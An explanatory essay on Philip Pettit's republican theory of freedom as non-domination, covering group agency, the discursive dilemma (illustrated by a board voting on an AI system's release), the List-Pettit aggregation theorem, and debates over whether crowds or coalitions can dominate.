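# Domination by group agents: states, firms and AI developers, and the checks that could bind them

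## What does it mean to be dominated?

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent uses that power. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, meaning "master", and slavery is the standard example, though the term also covers much milder cases. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, hold that freedom is the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, has given the fullest statement of this view and has been revising it since the 1990s. Its main rival is the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them.

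### The kindly master

The Romans illustrated the difference with a slave whose master is kind. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, Pettit makes the master gullible as well, so the slave gets his way in almost everything. If freedom means non-interference, this slave is free, or close to it, because nobody interferes with him. The Romans thought that was plainly wrong, since everything he does depends on his master's permission.

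The same structure occurs in ordinary employment. Suppose a company can dismiss an employee for speaking for or against the government, but lets her say what she likes during an election. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that she has latitude of speech but not liberty, because she can speak only as long as her employer permits it.

Isaiah Berlin, who gave the non-interference view its best-known modern form, pictured freedom as open doors. For a person to be free, every door must be open, including the ones the person doesn't want to go through. Thomas Hobbes had counted people as free if nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted, but Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts Berlin's point but adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any door at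 will, the doorkeeper ultimately decides where people go, even when every door is open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a further case that shows how much Berlin's view leaves out. A slave studies his master's moods, learns to stay on his good side and so suffers less interference every year. On the non-interference view, he is becoming freer by changing his manners, much as Hobbes's prisoner frees himself by changing his wishes. Most people would agree that the slave's life has improved, but few would call the improvement freedom. A reform that cut back the master's legal authority would seem a different kind of gain.

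Whole peoples have made the same complaint. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but passed a companion act declaring its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the English had the power to take one penny from the colonists, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have". Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made the same point when he wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

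Interference can be bad even when no one is dominated. A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail under public rules that no official can bend. Its members would have no master but hardly any choices. Few people would want to live there, which suggests that non-interference has some value of its own. Republicans disagree about how to accommodate this. Some treat non-interference as a separate good equal in weight to non-domination, and others treat it as a lesser one. A second criticism is that only the likelihood of interference should worry anyone. Its strength depends on how far people can rely on a power-holder's good will.

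### Where the idea comes from

Roman law divided people into the free and the enslaved, and Roman writers equated the free person, the *liber*, with the citizen. The idea passed through the city republics of northern Italy, the Dutch Republic and the English writers of the seventeenth century to the American and French revolutions. Its modern revival owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner. Bourke reports in *Finding Freedom* that the central claim of Skinner's book *Liberty as Independence* is that this conception was dominant in European thought from Roman times until the eighteenth century, when freedom as the absence of restraint replaced it. As Queen Mary University of London's *What does it mean to be free?* summarises it, opponents of radical movements for democracy overturned the older ideal. One of them, William Paley, objected in 1785 to definitions of liberty that "inflame expectations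 that can never be gratified".

Classical writers in the republican tradition mostly reserved the status of a free person for propertied, native-born men, and modern republicans have had to argue that this was a prejudice of the time and that the ideal itself does not require it. Moyn (2025) complains that Skinner has never taken much interest in what freedom is for. Whether the older conception of freedom is the better one depends on cases like the slave's and the employee's, and Skinner's history cannot settle that even if it is right in every detail.

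Pettit developed a theory from this history in *Republicanism* (1997), which gave "freedom as non-domination" its name, and extended it in *On the People's Terms* (2012) and *Just Freedom* (2014). "Republican" here refers to this tradition of thought, not to any political party, and it doesn't imply hostility to kings. After 1660, many English writers in the tradition preferred to call themselves commonwealthmen because they had come to think that the absence of a monarch mattered less than they had supposed.

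### From a choice to an unchecked power

Pettit builds his definition from single choices. A choice is a set of options that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and the person can take or leave each option as she wishes. Differences that do not matter to her do not make separate options. If she wants to put her view to a newspaper and does not care whether she does it by letter or email, those are two ways of taking one option.

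One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a woman's bicycle. Someone who destroys the bicycle removes her option of riding it. Someone who slashes the tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Someone who persuades her, if she is easily cowed, that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. A penalty also replaces an option, because speaking one's mind is a different option from speaking one's mind and losing one's job for it. An offer of a reward is usually not interference, because a person who can refuse it keeps all her options and gains another. An offer she cannot refuse does reduce her freedom, even if she welcomes it.

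Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, think this is too broad and count only the removal of an option as a loss of freedom. They can still explain what is bad about a penalty, because it removes the possibility of taking the option without being penalized. Pettit finds it more natural to say that the penalty itself makes the original choice less free, but for most purposes the two descriptions apply to the same cases.

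Illness and bad weather limit what a person can do, but they do not interfere with anyone, because they are not the acts of an agent. These limits can still lead to domination, since someone who cannot afford food or medical care may have to accept whatever terms others set.

An agent dominates a person in a choice to the extent that it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will. Domination comes in degrees, since interference may be easy or risky, the penalty the agent can impose may be heavy or slight, and the opportunity to interfere may last a lifetime or an evening. An employer who must show cause and follow a set procedure before dismissing anyone has less power over the staff than one who can dismiss them on a whim.

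Older texts, including Pettit's early work, call this kind of power "arbitrary", meaning that its holder can use it without being answerable to anything outside his own will. Whether a power is arbitrary in this sense is a question of fact. The word does not mean random, since a slave who can predict his master's every mood is no less a slave. It does not mean unjust either, and Pettit therefore distinguishes an unchecked power to interfere from a power to interfere unjustly. A scrupulous employer who can dismiss workers at will has the first, even if he would only ever dismiss people who deserved it. If injustice were part of the definition, nobody could identify domination without first having a theory of justice, and domination could not help explain why an arrangement is unjust. Since 2012 Pettit has preferred the word "uncontrolled" to avoid the misreading.

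Republicans disagree about what it takes to check a power. Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with Pettit, has argued that effective, publicly known rules are enough. Pettit thinks the people exposed to the power must themselves control it. In his example, a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however hard she begs. He can now refuse her the key, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. Lovett was once willing to say that a regime like South African apartheid might stop dominating people if it kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would remain oppressive on other grounds. Many will find that hard to accept, which is a strong reason to ask who writes the rules as well as whether anyone enforces them. On either view, a check must be a constraint that the power-holder cannot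 lift at will, so a promise to behave well does not count.

### From a choice to a person

For Pettit, a person, as opposed to a single choice, is dominated when another agent has unchecked power over their basic liberties. This limit excludes trivial cases, such as a stranger who can take the last seat in a café before someone else gets to it. The stranger briefly has unchecked power over one of that person's choices, but hardly anyone would call that oppression. The basic liberties are the choices that are important for living well in a given society and that law can secure for everyone at once. The usual examples are speech, association, religion, movement, owning property and changing jobs.

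A liberty can be basic only if everyone can exercise it at once. There can be no basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes, because people could not all exercise it together. Nor can there be one to address an assembly whenever one likes, since speeches would lose their point if everyone talked at once. Rules of the road and rules of debate turn these into freedoms that people can share. On this account, law therefore helps to create the basic liberties as well as protect them, and a society with different technology or customs may need a different list.

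Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from the others' power to interfere. The test requires far less than total protection. Trivial penalties may not matter, and the law may not need to restrain the rich and powerful where the fear of disgrace reliably does so. The test also permits inequality. Some people may travel by private aircraft and others by bus, as long as the difference in wealth does not give the first group power over the second.

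Outward signs of equality don't reliably show who would pass this test. Mounk recalls that at Trinity College, Cambridge, the fellows dined at a raised table and walked on lawns forbidden to students, yet his teachers expected him to contradict them. At a German theatre where he later worked, everyone was on informal terms and drank beer together, but he did not dare to disagree with the director, even about football.

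The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on their temperament. A timid person may cringe before people who have no power over her, and a brave one may defy a master who could ruin him. Pettit adds that local standards determine what is a good reason, which makes the test look vulnerable. In a society where nearly everybody, including wives, thinks it sensible to defer to husbands, nothing may seem wrong by local standards. The political theorist Michael Thompson has argued more generally that domination often works by shaping what people accept as legitimate, and that the republican picture of a master with a whip leaves this out. Pettit can reply that the husband has power whatever anyone thinks of it, but this reply relies on the definition of domination and gets little support from the test.

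Philosophers also disagree about whether fleeting power counts as domination. Pettit is inclined to say that a mugger with a gun dominates his victim for as long as the encounter lasts. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks this conclusion is misleading because it considers only the interaction between two people and ignores the social structure around them. If a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner, he has power over his victim for a minute, but law and custom still allow others to treat the robber as property. Pettit has since distinguished power that rests on a lucky opportunity from power that rests on a lasting inequality, but he still counts both as domination. The two accounts will usually agree about employers and governments, because law or custom backs their power.

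### Who has to know

A person can be dominated without knowing it. If she discovers years later that someone else could have interfered in her basic liberties, she learns that she had been less free than she thought, even though no one interfered and she was never afraid.

A dominating agent, unlike the person he dominates, must know that he can interfere. Suppose a landlord inherits a house and does not realise that the lease allows him to evict the tenant overnight. In Pettit's terms, he has the material means of interfering but not yet the power, because he cannot evict the tenant at will without knowing that he can. The domination begins when he reads the lease, even though the tenant notices no change.

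Niko Kolodny, a philosopher and critic of the republican view, doubts that ignorance of this kind can matter so much. If people could join forces against someone but don't know it, he objects, their ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them, and they are likely to find out. Pettit grants that they may well find out, but concludes only that domination is then likely to arise, not that it already exists. On either view, the tenant has good reason to get the lease changed.

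### Private and public masters

Roman republicans had separate words for the power of private masters, *dominium*, and that of the state, *imperium*. Pettit calls domination by private parties horizontal and domination by the state vertical. Horizontal domination can arise between husbands and wives, as it did under the old marriage laws, or between corporations and their customers. The remedy is mostly law, from criminal and employment law to a guaranteed minimum of income, education and medical care, so that nobody has to submit to another's power to get by. But a state strong enough to provide all this can also dominate people. Citizens cannot protect themselves from the state individually, as an employee might from an employer by finding another job. They have to control it together, and Pettit has a separate standard, the tough-luck test, for whether they control it well enough.

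By this definition, an organised group can dominate people just as an individual can, because it too can hold unchecked power over their basic liberties. The employer who can dismiss at will is often a company, and the power that the American colonists resented belonged to a parliament. In Pettit's smaller-scale examples, a town council dominates the residents of one quarter if it is free to discriminate against them, and a team of lifeguards dominates bathers if it has unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim. The largest groups, states and firms, hold more unchecked power than any private master could.

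## When is a group an agent?

Only an agent can dominate anyone, and many groups are not agents. Red-haired people and the customers of a bank are both groups, but neither group can decide anything. A firm or a state apparently can, and Pettit attributes the difference to how such bodies organise their members.

### Three ways of combining

Pettit distinguishes three levels at which people's actions can combine. At the lowest level, separate actions add up to an effect nobody intended. When drivers hear of a petrol shortage and all fill their tanks, the price goes up, though none of them wanted that. Markets work this way all the time. They can make people rich or ruin them, but they have no goals and make no decisions.

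At the next level, many people perform one action together. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes bathers who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, nobody can or will do it alone, and everyone can see that a human chain would reach far enough. Each joins the chain expecting that enough others will join too. The bathers have a common goal and a plan, but only for this emergency. One can guess what helpful people would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had all been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, but nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done.

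At the highest level, many people together form a single agent, such as a political party, a firm, a church or a state. These bodies have procedures for working out what to do as circumstances change. The procedures determine, if only roughly, how a firm would respond to a new competitor or a strike, and its response could be the same even after half the staff has left.

On Pettit's account, an agent reliably forms beliefs about its circumstances and reliably acts on them to achieve its goals. Pursuing a goal is not enough. A sunflower keeps turning towards the sun, but it copes with only one simple kind of change. Pettit contrasts it with a robot that stands fallen bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. The robot needs sensors to detect which objects have fallen, and it has to adjust its movements to each one's size, shape and distance. An agent can still make occasional mistakes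 in belief or action. In bad light the robot may misjudge where a bottle is, and it may knock a glass off the table while trying to right it.

This is a low standard, which a firm can meet without consciousness or feeling. The firm needs goals, such as profit; ways of finding out how things stand, such as sales reports and audits; and procedures that turn this information into instructions for its staff.

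Ants and bees act together automatically, but members of a human group agent must knowingly go along with what it requires of them and accept that others will play their parts too. In Pettit's terms, they must take part intentionally, but not necessarily voluntarily. For example, a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation has no real choice, but she still helps to make up the firm as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what it does.

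### Three directors and a release decision

Members need something to follow if they are to go along with their group. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes proposed that this could be either the word of a single spokesperson or the vote of a majority. Majority voting can leave a group with a set of judgments that no agent could act on, though it seems fairer than following a spokesperson and most committees would say they decide this way.

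Suppose three directors of a company must decide whether to release a new AI system. They agree that the company may release it if and only if two claims are true: it is safe, meaning it will not cause harm in ordinary use (p), and it is secure, meaning outsiders cannot steal it or tamper with it (q).

| | Is it safe? (p) | Is it secure? (q) | Is it both, so that it may go out? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
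| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. A and C both oppose the release, for different reasons, and B is satisfied on both counts. Yet the board has decided, by majority each time, that the system is safe, that it is secure, and that it is not both. If an engineer asks the company whether she should do more work on safety or security, it will tell her that neither needs more work, but it still won't allow her to release the system.

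The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the problem in courts where several judges sit together. Pettit extended it to any group that has to judge connected questions, and named it the discursive dilemma. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes two ways a group might vote after debating such a question. If the directors vote only on the release, they reject it by two votes to one. If they vote separately on safety and security and let those results decide the release, they approve it. The same three people, with the same opinions, reach opposite decisions depending on which questions the chair puts to a vote.

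### What List and Pettit proved

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule in a very general class can solve the problem.

Take a group of two or more people and a list of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and their negations, where p and q are logically independent of each other. A set of judgments on this list is rational if it is complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains everything on the list that follows from what it contains). Each member has a rational set of judgments. An aggregation rule takes all the members' sets and produces one set for the group. The theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

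- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rational sets of judgments that the members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: all members count equally, so if two of them swapped all their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
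- *Collective rationality*: the group's own set of judgments is rational too.

No rule meets all four. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it, so propositions with equally many supporters must get the same result. In the table, "safe", "secure" and "not both" have two supporters each. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "not safe", "not secure" and "both", which is also a contradiction.

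Larger boards have the same problem. If the number of directors is odd and the extra ones split evenly between thinking the system both safe and secure and thinking it neither, the three propositions still have equally many supporters. If the number is even, a single question can cause the problem, because p and "not p" tie when the directors divide equally. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't help, since the group may then accept neither a proposition nor its negation, and so fail to be complete.

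A group can escape this problem only by giving up one of the conditions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, relaxes universal domain. He shows that majority voting produces consistent judgments if the number of members is odd and their opinions have a structure he calls unidimensional alignment. This means that the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The person in the middle then always votes with the majority, so the group's judgments match hers and are consistent if hers are. The three directors cannot be lined up this way. Only B accepts the release, only A rejects security and only C rejects safety, so each of the three would need to stand at one of the line's two ends. A like-minded board may never face the dilemma, but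 a company's rules cannot guarantee that its directors will be like-minded.

Giving up anonymity allows a single member to decide everything, which guarantees consistency but leaves the other members with no say. Voting only on safety and security gives up systematicity, because the board then treats the question of release differently from the questions that release depends on.

### How a group can disagree with its members

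Pettit's own solution also gives up systematicity, but in a more flexible way. He calls it the straw-vote procedure, and Pettit sets it out in five steps:

1. The members vote on each question as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it for the time being.
4. If it is not, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They remove the conflict by rejecting one or more of those votes.

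The directors vote first that the system is safe and then that it is secure. Their third vote, that it is not both, conflicts with the first two. They now have to discuss the conflict, and they can decide that the system isn't safe after all, that it isn't secure, or that it is both and may be released. If nobody will change their mind, they have failed to form a group agent and may have to disband. The procedure has many variants. For instance, a committee could check the votes for consistency, or list the consistent combinations and let all the members choose among them.

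Any way of making the company's views consistent overrules a majority of the directors on at least one question. If the directors stand by their votes on safety and security, the company's view is that the system may be released, although two of the three directors think it may not. Now suppose the system must also be lawful, and A doubts only its security, B only its lawfulness and C only its safety. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so a board that stands by those votes must approve the release even though all three directors believe it should not go ahead.

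Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own. The company's view on the release still depends on what the directors think and say to one another, but nobody could work it out from their views on the release alone.

The procedure doesn't specify who decides which vote to reconsider. Two boards with identical opinions may end up with different views, and if a chair or a committee settles the conflicts, much of the group's power passes to them. Pettit maintains that the members as a whole remain in charge. That is plausible for three directors who talk until they agree, but less so for a large company, where most members never learn that there was a conflict.

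### When one person speaks for the group

Hobbes's other model, the single spokesperson, avoids the dilemma. The spokesperson announces what the group wants and believes, and tells the members how to act on it. He may leave daily business to standing routines and step in only when something goes wrong. His announcements create the group's beliefs rather than report existing ones, because the members have agreed to act on whatever he declares.

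Pettit regards this as a degenerate case of group agency. It looks more like one individual who has got many others to act on his desires and beliefs than like a group with a mind of its own. Organisation has made him far more powerful without creating a second agent.

Who dominates the people exposed to a company's power depends on how the company makes decisions. If a founder holds most of the votes and can dismiss any director who objects, those people are exposed to the founder's power, and replacing the founder could change how the company uses that power. If the directors decide together by something like a straw vote, replacing any one of them may make no difference, so a remedy has to change the company's procedures. Pettit says few bodies operate under a single spokesperson, but many firms and governments fall between these two cases, and their formal rules may not show how close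 they are to rule by one person.

### Making plans and following them

Groups also differ in the range of situations they can handle. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes plan-making groups from plan-taking ones. A plan-making group can pursue a goal across an open-ended range of circumstances, because it can work out a new plan when something new happens. A plan-taking group can pursue a goal only in the limited number of circumstances for which it already has a plan.

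His examples are a local council and the lifeguards it hires for the weekend. The council aims to reduce dangers to the public, and it does whatever seems best on the roads, in the schools or at the beach. The lifeguards have separate plans for a swimmer who has been carried out to sea by a current, one who has cramp in deep water and one who is drifting towards sharp rocks. If toxic algae appeared in the bay, the council could order tests, close the beach or change its budget. The lifeguards might well think of something too, but they would be improvising, much like the bathers who formed the chain.

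Both kinds of group can dominate, but a plan-taking group can do so only in the matters its plans cover. Lifeguards, for example, may be able to keep someone out of the water permanently, but they cannot raise her taxes or take her house.

Pettit used to say that only groups that make plans have a will, but he has now dropped that restriction, at least for this paper. His terms are not quite consistent. He first defines both groups that make plans and groups that follow ready ones as agents, but later describes a people that follows ready plans as "a team, not an agency". The boundary between the two kinds is also hard to draw. A team with a thousand ready plans may behave much like a group that makes new ones, and lifeguards who meet every Friday to revise their plans have arguably begun to make them. The distinction matters because Pettit needs it, mainly to explain how the people can control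 a government without becoming a new master themselves.

### Are group agents real?

List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states really are agents, over and above the individuals who compose them. Many economists would disagree. The classic statement of their view is by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described the firm as a nexus of contracts, a point where agreements among owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers meet. On this view, saying that the firm has decided something is a convenient way of talking about what some of these people did.

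Pettit replies that trees and human beings consist entirely of cells, yet nobody concludes that they do not exist. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a thing cannot be real if it consists entirely of other things, but it does not show that a firm is an agent, because a market consists of contracts too. A firm differs from a market because its contracts set up procedures for forming judgments, correcting them and acting on them. An employment contract, for example, leaves most of a worker's tasks to later instructions, so the firm needs some way of deciding what those instructions will be. One can therefore accept everything the economists say about contracts and still think that some bundles of contracts are agents.

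Lars Moen makes a more awkward objection. He denies that treating a group as an agent helps people to predict and explain what the group does, which is one reason for treating it that way. He argues that List and Pettit overlook how members act strategically towards one another. Suppose that, in the release decision, the board votes only on safety and security. A, who thinks that the system is safe but not secure, can foresee that the company will release it. He can stop the release by voting, against his real opinion, that the system is unsafe. C can do the same by voting that it is insecure. The company then holds the system back, and we can explain this by what A or C wanted and how each expected the others to vote, without referring to a separate "view of the company".

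Strategic voting makes it risky to take a group's declared judgments at face value, but it may not remove the need to appeal to group agents when explaining large organisations. An outsider rarely knows who voted strategically at a car manufacturer or a finance ministry, and will usually predict better from the organisation's goals, rules and past decisions. Moen also allows that it may be right to hold certain groups responsible for what they do, however their actions are best explained.

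Hobbes would have accepted that groups can be persons, but only by a kind of fiction. In *Leviathan*, a crowd becomes one person when it has one representative, and the unity belongs to the representative, not the crowd. Even a bridge can be a person in this sense if it has an overseer to act for it. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) reopens the question of whether group agency is a fiction, this time in opposition to List and Pettit. Pettit's own account offers some support for the view that it is. If a group believes whatever its authorised voice declares, its beliefs look rather like those of a character in a novel, who believes whatever the author writes.

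The difference is that the members of a company act on its declared beliefs, and outsiders can hold the company to them. Pettit points out that someone who announces an intention and does not carry it out can say that she misread her own mind, or that she changed it. A company cannot say that it misread its mind, because the announcement created the intention. If it makes a formal pledge, it cannot excuse itself by saying that it changed its mind either. Companies can therefore sign contracts, build trust, and sue or be sued. Like Hobbes, Pettit calls anything that can present itself to others in this way a person, by which he means only that it can play a person's part, not that it has a person's moral status. Even Kolodny agrees that a state's decisions and actions are structured enough for it to have a will.

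Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, agrees with List and Pettit that groups can be agents, but argues that this fits badly with their view that human beings are the only natural persons. The board had to work to make its judgments coherent. Rovane holds that rational unity always takes such effort, in a human being as much as in a board, and that it can extend over several people or cover only part of one. A director's thoughts about the release may belong to the company's point of view, while she reasons separately as a parent or a voter. Rovane concludes that people who form a group agent typically cannot be fully unified agents across their whole lives.

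If Rovane is right, agency alone cannot explain why human beings matter in a way that firms do not. Pettit thinks they do matter in this way, since he accepts that the domination of a group matters only through its effects on the group's members. He could say that moral status depends on something else, such as the capacity to suffer, which a company lacks however well it reasons. He can say this consistently because his standard for agency does not require feeling, but then we cannot infer what rights firms should have from the fact that group agents are real. Rovane's claim about divided lives is harder to dismiss, because most people have met an official who admitted she thought a rule was wrong but still enforced it against them.

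## Can a crowd, a market or a possible coalition dominate?

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, and he relies on the people as a whole to stop the state from doing so. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this commits Pettit to finding domination everywhere, because ordinary people could always band together against anyone. Other critics think Pettit finds too little domination, because markets and customs can dominate people with no agent behind them.

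### Three masters and a slave

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. In Simpson's case Nearly Coordinated Masters, one master is ready to attack and the other two, who are kind, refuse to join her. Simpson thinks each of the kind masters clearly dominates the slave, since either could bring about an attack just by changing her mind. In Non-Coordinating Masters, all three are kind. Two of them would have to change their minds before an attack could happen, but Simpson argues that they still dominate him.

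One reason is that it makes sense for the slave to flatter his masters in both cases, and republicans treat the need to please powerful people as a mark of unfreedom. Simpson's other reason is an example set in an Indian village. A young Dalit, a member of the castes once called Untouchable, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off a single attacker. But an angry Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, is looking for someone to help attack him, and the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders refusing. Suppose that everyone in the village comes to reject the caste system, and the Dalit draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions protect him, and they could abandon those as easily as a kind master could abandon her kindness. Simpson argues that anyone who thinks the kind master's slave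 is unfree must say the same of the Dalit in the reformed village.

He calls this polyadic domination. A group dominates someone in this way when its members, by coordinating, have an uncontrolled power to interfere with her. They need not form a group agent, just as two people don't form one when one holds a ladder steady while the other climbs it. Everyone in society, including kings and generals, is exposed to such groups. Hobbes had observed that the weakest can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others". Protectors do not solve the problem, because they could band together too. Moral progress would not solve it either, because even in a community of saints, only the saints' own wills would hold them back.

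### If the people can check the state

Pettit could reply that domination requires a single agent whose decision settles whether the victim suffers interference. Kolodny has proposed a test that fits this reply, though he does not endorse it. Under this test, a person has the power to interfere with you if you would suffer interference were they to will it while everyone else's will stayed the same. In Nearly Coordinated Masters, each kind master has this power because the hostile one is already willing to help, but none of the three has it when all are kind.

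Simpson objects that by this test the people have no power over the state, because no citizen could bring down a government if everyone else stayed at home. Yet Pettit needs the people to have that power, because otherwise nothing checks the state. Treating the people's power as only the sum of what each can do alone would not help. If a nuclear launch requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment, the three can launch a strike together although none of them can do so alone.

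Simpson therefore adds a test he calls Can Do Together. A group passes if its members would succeed in interfering if they all willed to do so by coordinating, while everybody outside the group stayed as they are. By this test the citizens can check the state, but the three kind masters can also attack the slave. Pettit then faces a dilemma, because crowds dominate everyone if people who have not yet joined forces can have a power together, and the state dominates everyone if they cannot.

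Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with being exposed to other people's power, as long as their own good character restrains them. He thinks this explains why the older republicans cared so much about civic virtue, which has only a supporting role in Pettit's theory.

### What would-be attackers need to know

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that self-restraint is not a check, and that in normal times the people are only potentially a team that could resist an abusive government. But they deny that every set of people who might form a team already has the powers the team would have.

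In their example, a woman runs through a park every evening. Any two people who live along the route could attack her successfully, but one alone could not. Suppose that two of them want to attack her and would each welcome an accomplice. Lovett and Pettit argue that these two still lack the power to do it if neither knows about the other. Both must know that they share the wish, and each must know that the other knows. They must also share a strategy, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even raising the idea with each other is risky, because most people would be appalled. If they do find each other and agree on a plan, they become a gang, which can dominate.

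A team can dominate without wanting to interfere. Lovett and Pettit call a team capable if its members, once they wished to act together, would know that they shared the wish and know how to act on it, or at least how to meet and make a plan. A merely potential team would still have to acquire this knowledge.

An informal crowd can meet this standard. Suppose a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The other customers are all white, and they all know that if one of them tells her to get out, nobody will object and the rest will help remove her. They have no leader or rules, and some may never have met, but they dominate her even if they leave her alone this time. If each customer were hostile but didn't know that the others were, she would still be in danger, but they would not yet have the power to throw her out together.

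### Possible for and possible that

Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust*, in 2019, and Kolodny renewed the charge in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Kolodny thinks you would plausibly suffer interference if every other will, individual or corporate, turned against you. He infers that on the republican view nobody can escape domination.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that a crowd, a market or a possible coalition cannot dominate, and he distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Sometimes it is possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, because it already exists and could interfere if it wished. In other cases it is only possible *that* such an agent will come to exist, or that an existing one will gain the means to interfere. A neighbour who holds a key to your house has you in his power in a way that a neighbour who might one day steal a key does not. You should worry about each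 to the extent that he is likely to break in. But only the neighbour with the key gives you a further ground for complaint, however unlikely he is to use it.

This answers Kolodny's question as he put it, because imagining that all those people turn against you at once does not show that they could already act together. But this answer doesn't show which crowds already have a power and which might only acquire one. The customers in a racist café already have it and the two strangers who live by the park do not, but many groups fall somewhere in between.

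### How easily could a coalition form?

The three masters are one such group. Lovett and Pettit admit that such a small group might find it very easy to meet their conditions, and that any defiance by the slave might prompt the masters to do so. The slave then has reason to fear the masters before they dominate him, and he seems to fail the eyeball test.

They answer that the test applies only where someone already has the power to interfere. They compare it to checking whether a child has recovered from measles. The disappearance of the spots is good evidence of recovery only if the child had measles. On their view, the slave fears the likelihood that his masters will acquire a power over him.

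This saves the definition, but it makes a great deal depend on one short conversation. A slave whose masters could reach an agreement this afternoon has nearly as much reason to flatter them as one whose masters reached it yesterday. The reformed village is an even harder case for Lovett and Pettit. If everybody at the well suddenly wanted to attack the Dalit, a single shout might be enough to show them that they agreed, so these decent people may already be a capable team. Lovett and Pettit could reply that nobody would dare to shout first, for fear of being condemned by the neighbours. The expected condemnation is an external obstacle for any one villager, but for the villagers as a group it is self-restraint, which Lovett and Pettit agree is not a check.

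*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) uses game theory to state more exactly what a group must be able to do to dominate someone. It starts with one person, A, who can make an action costly for another, B. Let *v* be the value to A of stopping B, and *c* the cost to A of intervening. B will act if A leaves her alone and give up if he intervenes. A gets *v* − *c* if he intervenes and nothing if he doesn't, so he intervenes whenever *v* is greater than *c*. A has the ability to stop B if he would intervene were he to care enough about stopping her, whatever he cares about now.

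The law can constrain this ability by raising *c*. If A could hold B captive in her house but would go to prison for years, A would have to be deranged to find it worthwhile. Ingham and Lovett think we can usually ignore that possibility. They point out that hardly any protection would be good enough if we had to take every possible preference into account.

Ingham and Lovett argue that a group has an ability only if its members would actually coordinate, supposing each cared enough about the shared aim. Most groups would fail even then, because each member may wait for others to go first or doubt that they will follow. In their view, citizens of a well-ordered republic can overcome these barriers when they need to control at least some officials, but random collections of strangers cannot overcome them to attack someone.

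How easily a coalition can form therefore matters a good deal to both arguments. Simpson thinks that joint attacks are easy, and that readers in rich, stable countries fail to see this because they seldom see crowds act spontaneously. He was writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city where people still remembered anti-Muslim riots from years before. Lovett and Pettit quote his remarks about stable countries with approval, but conclude that governments can make people freer by making joint attacks hard to organise. If they are right, republican freedom is possible, but it will be much less secure for a minority in a town with a history of riots than for most people in a quiet suburb.

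### Why drivers cannot attack cyclists

Lovett and Pettit must still explain why citizens who can resist their government cannot turn on a fellow citizen. They think that citizens can resist when everyone knows that protesters will have wide support, and when civic groups are ready to organise them. Memories of successful protests also help, because they show people how to protest. None of this would help someone to raise a mob against a neighbour, and people who are quick to resist abuses of the constitution would probably also resist anyone who tried. But Lovett and Pettit do not expect every democracy to meet these conditions. Where the authorities intimidate protesters, or most people have stopped caring about politics, the people may be unable to act as a team even against the government.

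Pettit now makes the point with his distinction between plan-making and plan-taking groups. The people are a plan-taking team, as the lifeguards were. Their constitution and customs give them plans for electing representatives, challenging laws in court and protesting in the streets. Each citizen can play a part in these plans because each can expect others to play theirs. But the people have no such plan for singling out one citizen to persecute.

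Pettit takes a comparison from Lovett. Drivers who follow the rules of the road together avoid collisions, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together. No rule sets out what each driver should do in such an attack, or gives him reason to expect the others to do it too.

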